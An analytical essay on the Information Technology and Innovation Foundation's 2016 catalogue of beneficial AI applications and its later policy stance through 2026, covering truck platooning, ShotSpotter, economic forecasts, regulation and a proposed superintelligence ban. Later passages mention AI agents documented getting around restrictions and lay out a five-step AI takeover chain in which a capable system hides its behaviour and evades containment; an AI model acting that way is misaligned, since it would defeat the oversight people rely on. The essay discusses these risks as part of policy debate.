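Truck platooning links lorries electronically so they can follow one another closely, which reduces air resistance and saves fuel. In 2016 several convoys crossed Europe to Rotterdam, with a driver in every cab. AIChE covered the crossing under the headline *Truck Platooning Convoys Make First Trip Across Europe, Saving Diesel Fuel* (2016), although ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, notes that the trip "was not a research project". TNO (2021), a Dutch research organisation, cites fuel savings of up to 16 percent across a platoon, based mainly on experiments.

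Daimler tested platoons in ordinary traffic over thousands of miles of highway and then gave up on new trials, as Shiers (2019) reported in *Daimler to pull plug on truck platooning*. Its trucks chief said that platoons save fuel "in an ideal world, but not in real world traffic." Each time the trucks lost their connection, they had to accelerate to close the gap, which used up some of the savings. But the founder of Peloton, an American start-up that sold the technology, said that fuel results on public roads were even better than the company had expected from track tests, according to iMOVE Australia. Peloton closed in 2021, according to SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022), though possibly for reasons unrelated to its fuel results. Researchers were still testing a descendant of the 2016 system, on two trucks, for TNO's *Final evaluation report on vehicle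 data* (2023).

Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with a safety driver at the wheel. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended testing for months. At the end of 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Other companies have since put the technology into service. Uber customers in some American cities can now get a driverless car from Waymo, and Aurora is expanding its commercial freight business with driverless trucks that travel singly rather than in platoons. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a new model with cheaper hardware, designed to last a million miles.

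The mining company Rio Tinto had more success with AutoHaul, its system for driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia. The company made its first driverless delivery in July 2018 and was running the trains across its network by 2019. Driving on a private railway in a desert is much easier than driving in Pittsburgh. Truck-parking detection, which tells drivers where to find a free space for the night, also spread. Eight Midwestern states opened a joint information system in January 2019, though it uses several kinds of sensor and much of it needs little AI.

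Two of the five kinds of system therefore came into regular use within about three years. Five examples are too few to estimate a success rate for the other 65, and engineers can still learn from a project that closes. But a policymaker who read in 2016 that all five were already producing benefits would have been misled about at least four. Even AutoHaul did not make its first driverless delivery until nearly two years later.

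### Gunshots and weeds

A system can be in daily use for years while people still disagree about whether it helps. ShotSpotter uses microphones across a city to detect gunfire and alert the police. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined about 50,000 of its alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1 percent of them (*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, 2021).

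The company replied that a lack of evidence does not mean nobody fired a gun, and it claimed 97 percent accuracy. It is right about the evidence, because people who shoot into the air leave little behind and officers miss cartridge cases in the dark. But the 97 percent figure depended on police customers reporting errors, and an officer who finds an empty street cannot know whether there was an error to report. The true false alarm rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

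Even a perfect gunshot detector might not reduce violence. *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette, Green and colleagues, 2021) compared 68 counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. ShotSpotter usually covers only part of a county, so the study could have missed a local effect. The system might also help ambulances reach victims sooner, which arrest figures would not show. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

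Blue River's weeder has the better record. The tractor maker John Deere bought the company in 2017 for $305 million and developed its technology into See & Spray, a sprayer that detects weeds in much larger fields of maize, soya and cotton. Deere reported that customers used it on more than a million acres in 2024 and cut their use of certain herbicides by 59 percent on average. That figure is the seller's own and leaves out what farmers paid for the machine, but it measures something farmers care about and can check against their herbicide bills.

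### The forecasts

Castro and New also quoted forecasts for the whole economy. The market research firm IDC expected the American market for AI that analyses unstructured data, such as text and images, to reach $40 billion by 2020, and to bring businesses more than $60 billion a year in productivity gains. In 2020 IDC estimated worldwide spending on AI at about $50 billion and, counting more kinds of product, worldwide AI revenue at about $157 billion. Neither figure isolates the American market for unstructured data, so neither can be used to check the forecast. Both also measure what customers paid, which is weak evidence of how much more productive they became.

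The McKinsey Global Institute made a much larger forecast, that automating knowledge work could be worth at least $5.2 trillion a year worldwide by 2025. This was the potential value, and it included consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, which is not part of national income.

Nobody has measured exactly what McKinsey forecast. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, with no detectable effect on pay or hours. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. This is closer to what McKinsey forecast, but it covers one country and leaves out gains to businesses. These results are far below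 trillions of dollars, but they don't refute the forecast, because each captures only part of what McKinsey counted. They also predate the much more capable systems of 2026.

Accenture's forecast, that AI could add two percentage points to annual American economic growth by 2035, has nine years left to run.

### The case for the list

It would be unfair to judge the catalogue only as a set of measurements. HuffPost's *The promise of AI* credited it with staying grounded because it kept to software that does narrow tasks and avoided speculation about thinking machines. A few working examples are enough to correct someone who believes that AI is only a danger or only a subject for films, despite the failures elsewhere. The catalogue's breadth is also useful, because an official drafting a rule about automated decisions may be thinking of courts and banks and not realise that the same wording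 could cover a machine that weeds lettuce.

ITIF announced the list as evidence of AI's "overwhelmingly positive impact". To support that claim, Castro and New would have had to weigh the benefits against the costs, counting the projects that failed and the people whom AI harmed, such as a defendant held in jail because of a mistaken risk score. A claim only about what AI can do would not require this comparison.

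## How ITIF's position on AI developed after 2016

Apart from a friendly notice in HuffPost, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* attracted little attention in 2016. It was more useful inside ITIF, mainly as material for Castro and New's colleagues to reuse. It did not set the tone for the institute's later advocacy, because ITIF had already presented its Luddite Award and published Atkinson's paper on AI myths, both of which were combative.

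Castro reused parts of the report in *Digital Decision-Making*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 December 2017. He cited it in the first footnote as the source of his definition of AI. He also repeated its example of Siri, which could not drive a car or read medical records, and its forecasts from McKinsey, Accenture and IDC. His note for the IDC figure gives 29 September 2016 as the date he consulted the web page, eleven days before the date on the report, so he probably copied the note from there. McKinsey had estimated only what automating knowledge work could be worth by 2025, but Castro told the senators that it "will generate" between $5.2 trillion and $6.7 trillion.

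The policy arguments in the testimony were older. Castro cited a 2015 ITIF paper on public panics about privacy when he defended the innovation principle, and a January 2015 Center article for the claim that existing law can deal with discrimination by software. One of his 39 notes cites the 2016 report, and two cite Atkinson's paper. He also replaced the report's seven functions of AI with a different list of four, and the term "weak AI" with "narrow AI".

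### From a general message to 40 recommendations

ITIF's position became more specific after 2016. In December 2016, the White House published the study of automation and jobs that it had promised in October. In a response that New posted as *The White House Gets It Half Right on Artificial Intelligence*, Castro welcomed the proposals for research funding, better access to higher education, and a stronger safety net with retraining. He objected to the study's concerns that AI might destroy jobs faster than the economy could replace them and that it would increase inequality.

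Castro repeated Atkinson's argument that higher productivity puts more money into the economy and so creates work elsewhere. On inequality, he said only that the White House had given "undue credence" to speculation. But he agreed with the study that most of the new jobs would be in places like shops and restaurants, which tend to pay badly, and few would be in computer science. That counts against him on inequality, because a bookkeeper who lost her job to software and found one in a restaurant would probably earn less, while the owners of her old firm earned more.

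A year later Castro asked the Senate subcommittee for a national AI strategy that would cover research funding, skills, data sharing, a review of regulations that hinder AI, and official statistics on how many firms use it. The Chinese government's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 gave him another reason for urgency. He warned that China "could easily catch and surpass the United States".

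When a rule only postpones a benefit, the loss stops once the rule ends or companies have complied with it. Competition with China changes the argument about delay because a rival could use the time to take over a market or gain a military advantage, and that loss may be permanent. But a government that fears losing a race also has a reason to skip precautions it would otherwise think worthwhile, and Castro did not discuss that.

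New developed the strategy in *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), which has six goals and 40 recommendations, most of them addressed to Congress or a particular agency. He asked for at least $200 million more a year for AI research at the National Science Foundation, fellowships for at least 1,000 computer science students a year, and an increase in one research tax credit from 14 to 20 percent. He also proposed that federal agencies work with industry on plans for adopting AI in their sectors.

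New also gave a reason, which the 2016 report had not, for government to promote AI as well as leave it alone. He wrote that "a host of market failures" would otherwise keep adoption too slow. Hiring is one plausible example. A company gains when it hires a researcher away from a university, but the university's students lose a teacher and other companies lose the graduates. New wanted to pay up to 1,000 academics for five years on condition that they stayed. Market failure is a better argument for public money than a list of successful products, which might suggest that the market was already working well enough.

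Some of New's recommendations took ITIF well beyond the microscopes and crop forecasts in the catalogue, and would have worried the people the catalogue was meant to reassure. He criticised a National Science Foundation robotics programme for supporting only machines that assist workers, because AI that replaces a worker "does more to boost productivity". He also wanted Congress and the administration to reject bans on lethal autonomous weapons, arguing partly that foreign adversaries would pay little attention to such concerns.

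### Which harms need a rule

Castro told the senators that competition would often correct biased software. If a lender's algorithm kept turning down members of a minority who had good credit, a rival could make money by lending to them. This can happen only if the rival can tell that those applicants are creditworthy. Lenders that buy the same data or scoring software are likely to make the same mistake.

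In 2018 New and Castro proposed a principle they called algorithmic accountability, and New included it in the national strategy that December. It holds the operator of an algorithm responsible for serious harm. A bank, for example, could not excuse unlawfully turning down applicants by saying it had bought the software from someone else. New preferred this to a general duty to disclose how algorithms work, and he opposed creating a regulator only for algorithms. But he wanted existing regulators to hire people with the technical skill to examine algorithms, as the One Hundred Year Study had recommended in 2016.

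New compared the goal to car safety standards, which require cars to be reasonably safe, not perfect. The comparison is good, but it helps his opponents, because carmakers selling in the United States have to certify that a car meets the standards before they sell it. That requirement is quite different from the innovation principle that Castro had defended to the senators.

Two months later ITIF (2019) announced its report on the precautionary principle and described the AI debate as divided between people who want to enable innovation and people who want "to slow or stop it". Car standards and the Department of Transportation's staged rules for self-driving vehicles don't fit either side. ITIF's warning about policies built around "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" is strongest against a rule that nothing could satisfy, such as a demand for proof that a system will never cause harm.

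ITIF later returned to the word "legitimate", which Castro and New had left undefined. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, which ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features, separates three questions: whether a concern is legitimate, whether it needs regulation now, and whether that regulation has to be specific to AI. ITIF concludes that only a few concerns need AI-specific rules.

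This is an improvement. In the dispute over police facial recognition, a city councillor and the vendor could both accept that unequal error rates are a legitimate concern. They would then argue about whether the city needs a rule before the next arrest, and whether a general rule on identification evidence would be enough. They would still need a standard of proof, which the three questions do not supply, but each side would at least know what it had to show.

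### From Hollywood to superintelligence

ITIF's position changed most on advanced AI. In 2017, Castro told the senators that, for the foreseeable future, machines able to fully mimic the human brain would be found only in Hollywood scripts, "and not labs in Silicon Valley". He was much more cautious in September 2026, when he wrote in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that driverless cars and household robots still had serious limitations, but that these "do not mean that superintelligence is impossible or distant".

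ITIF's position changed gradually. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ITIF's *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023), issued on 29 March, carried the headline "Accelerate, Don't Pause", which would have suited the debate of 2015. That December the Senate invited an ITIF analyst, Hodan Omaar, to a forum on doomsday scenarios. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Omaar called talk of "God-like AI" misleading but took the underlying question more seriously than ITIF had before.

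Omaar recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. It did not, and stopping the research would have been a mistake. But Omaar added that experts disagreed about AGI and that policymakers could not know who was right, so they would have to "contend with the potential risks". Soares had said something similar at ITIF's debate eight years earlier.

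Castro used the collider again in September 2026, with a link to Omaar's statement, as one of several catastrophes that never happened. The example is weaker than it looks, because physicists had a good reason to dismiss the black hole. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, and there is no comparable record of superintelligent machines proving harmless.

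By then Castro spoke for the whole institute. He had succeeded Atkinson as president on 4 May 2026, after almost two decades at ITIF. ITIF said its board had chosen him unanimously, and Atkinson called him "a driving force" behind the institute's strategy. Much of ITIF's position stayed the same, which is not very surprising given his long role there.

### The argument over a ban

Castro argued against banning superintelligence in *The Dispatch* in December 2025. According to ITIF's summary, he said a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security, and that the government should rely on oversight "such as incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems". Those two measures are more concrete than anything Castro and New recommended in 2016. The summary also described current systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". Nine months later, Castro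 acknowledged that researchers had documented AI agents getting around restrictions and taking actions their developers did not anticipate, though in controlled environments.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Castro replied in an ITIF statement that the benefits of AI "are already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wanted Congress to strengthen safety research, testing and security work while development continued. He also argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would hand China the lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

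That is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that included China, which the statement did not address. It is also a concession, because if an advanced Chinese system would carry the same underlying risks, an American one presumably would too.

Many of the warnings now came from inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, warning that its developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing development of the most capable systems. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI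 and xAI backed Amodei, while David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, was dismissive.

Anthropic was also on ITIF's published list of donors that year. Castro's public disagreement with Anthropic's chief executive is some evidence for ITIF's claim that donors do not dictate its views, although other donors may well have preferred Castro's position.

Castro answered the warnings on 16 September. He noted that Musk had been saying such things since 2014. That is true but proves little, because ITIF has been giving its reply for about as long. His better argument was that nobody has an empirical basis for putting the probability of extinction at a figure like 10 percent, since there are no past AI takeovers to count and no model that derives such a probability from today's capabilities.

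He then broke the scenario into a chain of conditions:

1. AI becomes vastly more capable.
2. It acquires objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to act on them.
4. People fail to detect or contain what it does.
5. It overcomes the technical, institutional and physical obstacles that remain.

All five conditions are less likely to be met together than any one of them alone, which people who tell frightening stories often overlook. How much less likely depends on the probability of each condition, which Castro did not give. If each has a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones have been met, the chance of all five is about 0.03 percent. If each has a 63 percent chance, the result is about 10 percent, which is Hubinger's figure. Someone who thinks each condition is more likely than not can therefore reach a figure like his while taking all five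 into account.

A vastly more capable system would be better able to hide its behaviour and get past obstacles, so meeting the first condition makes the fourth and fifth more likely. Castro did not answer Dafoe and Russell's point that designers can create the conflict described in the second condition by mistake. He argued that more capable AI might be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and could help researchers test safeguards. Both are possible, but a system that recognises a dangerous action will avoid it only if its objectives give it a reason to.

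Castro wrote that researchers had demonstrated pieces of the chain but that there was "little evidence that the entire sequence will occur". Evidence of the entire sequence would come only with the catastrophe itself, so officials can't wait for it as they sensibly would with most risks. They have to act on some estimate in the meantime. Hubinger treats the probability as large, but carrying on at full speed also relies on an estimate, namely that the probability is small. Castro's partial answer was that uncertainty justifies research, and he listed work on containment, monitoring, alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The safety researchers had asked for much the same in 2016.

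### Who decides when to stop

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). ITIF responded in a post of 3 August, which its *Data Innovation* page summarises. It asked Congress to write the government's power to order such withdrawals into law, with clear standards and proportionate safeguards, so that developers and customers would know what to expect.

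In a September post, ITIF added that an emergency shutdown could be "one useful tool" but that a compulsory kill switch would not be feasible everywhere. ITIF now agreed with Russell that such a switch would not be enough, and asked for safeguards that make dangerous behaviour harder to start and quicker to contain.

In October Castro addressed the risk that competing companies would break antitrust law, which forbids collusion, by agreeing on how to develop their products. According to ITIF's *Publications* page, he believes that common safety standards are not inherently anticompetitive and that the law should let companies compete while working together against serious risks. This would make it easier for companies to agree on tests, but it would not necessarily protect an agreement to slow down, which Amodei wanted and Castro opposed.

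Congress was under growing pressure to act on AI but could not agree on what to do, as Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. In a memo called *Tech Realism*, the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way proposed a middle course between "Reckless Optimists", who oppose meaningful oversight, and "Reactionary Pessimists", who want to ban AI or pause it indefinitely. Third Way wanted safety guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers facing disruption, while innovation continued.

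Castro replied on 16 November in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). He called Third Way's priorities important but said they left out what government should do to spread the benefits of AI. He wanted faster adoption in health care, education and transport, and a national robotics strategy. He saw "a role" for retraining and a safety net but put more weight on moving workers quickly into more productive jobs. He contrasted this programme with a possible alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists, who might agree on pausing AI development, taxing AI companies heavily and halting data centre construction.

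Castro's own proposals included more federal money for AI safety research and support for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a government body. Ten years earlier, he and New had written that human-level AI might be as far away as ever.

Castro and Third Way are not very far apart. The harder question is whether a company should have to satisfy someone else before it releases a powerful model. Research funding and voluntary standards leave that decision with the company. An audit might take it out of the company's hands, depending on who orders the audit and what happens if the model fails. A supporter of compulsory checks could quote New's comparison with cars, and Castro would presumably answer that regulators know how to crash-test a car but not yet how to test for superintelligence. The lack of such a test is a good reason to be careful about what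 a rule requires, and also a reason to doubt a company's own assurance that its model is safe.

ITIF has also estimated the economic cost of delay, which Castro and New never did. In October 2026 it said that $260 billion of cancelled data centre investments that year could mean the loss of more than two million jobs and $294 billion in economic activity. These figures seem to overstate the net loss, because a company that cancels one data centre may build it in another state or spend the money on something else, which also creates jobs. Castro made a similar point to the senators in 2017, when he criticised people who count the jobs that automation removes but forget the ones that appear elsewhere.

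He had also suggested at the time that the Census Bureau work out how to measure businesses' adoption of AI. On 5 November 2026, ITIF was still asking federal agencies for better data on how AI was affecting employment, wages and productivity.
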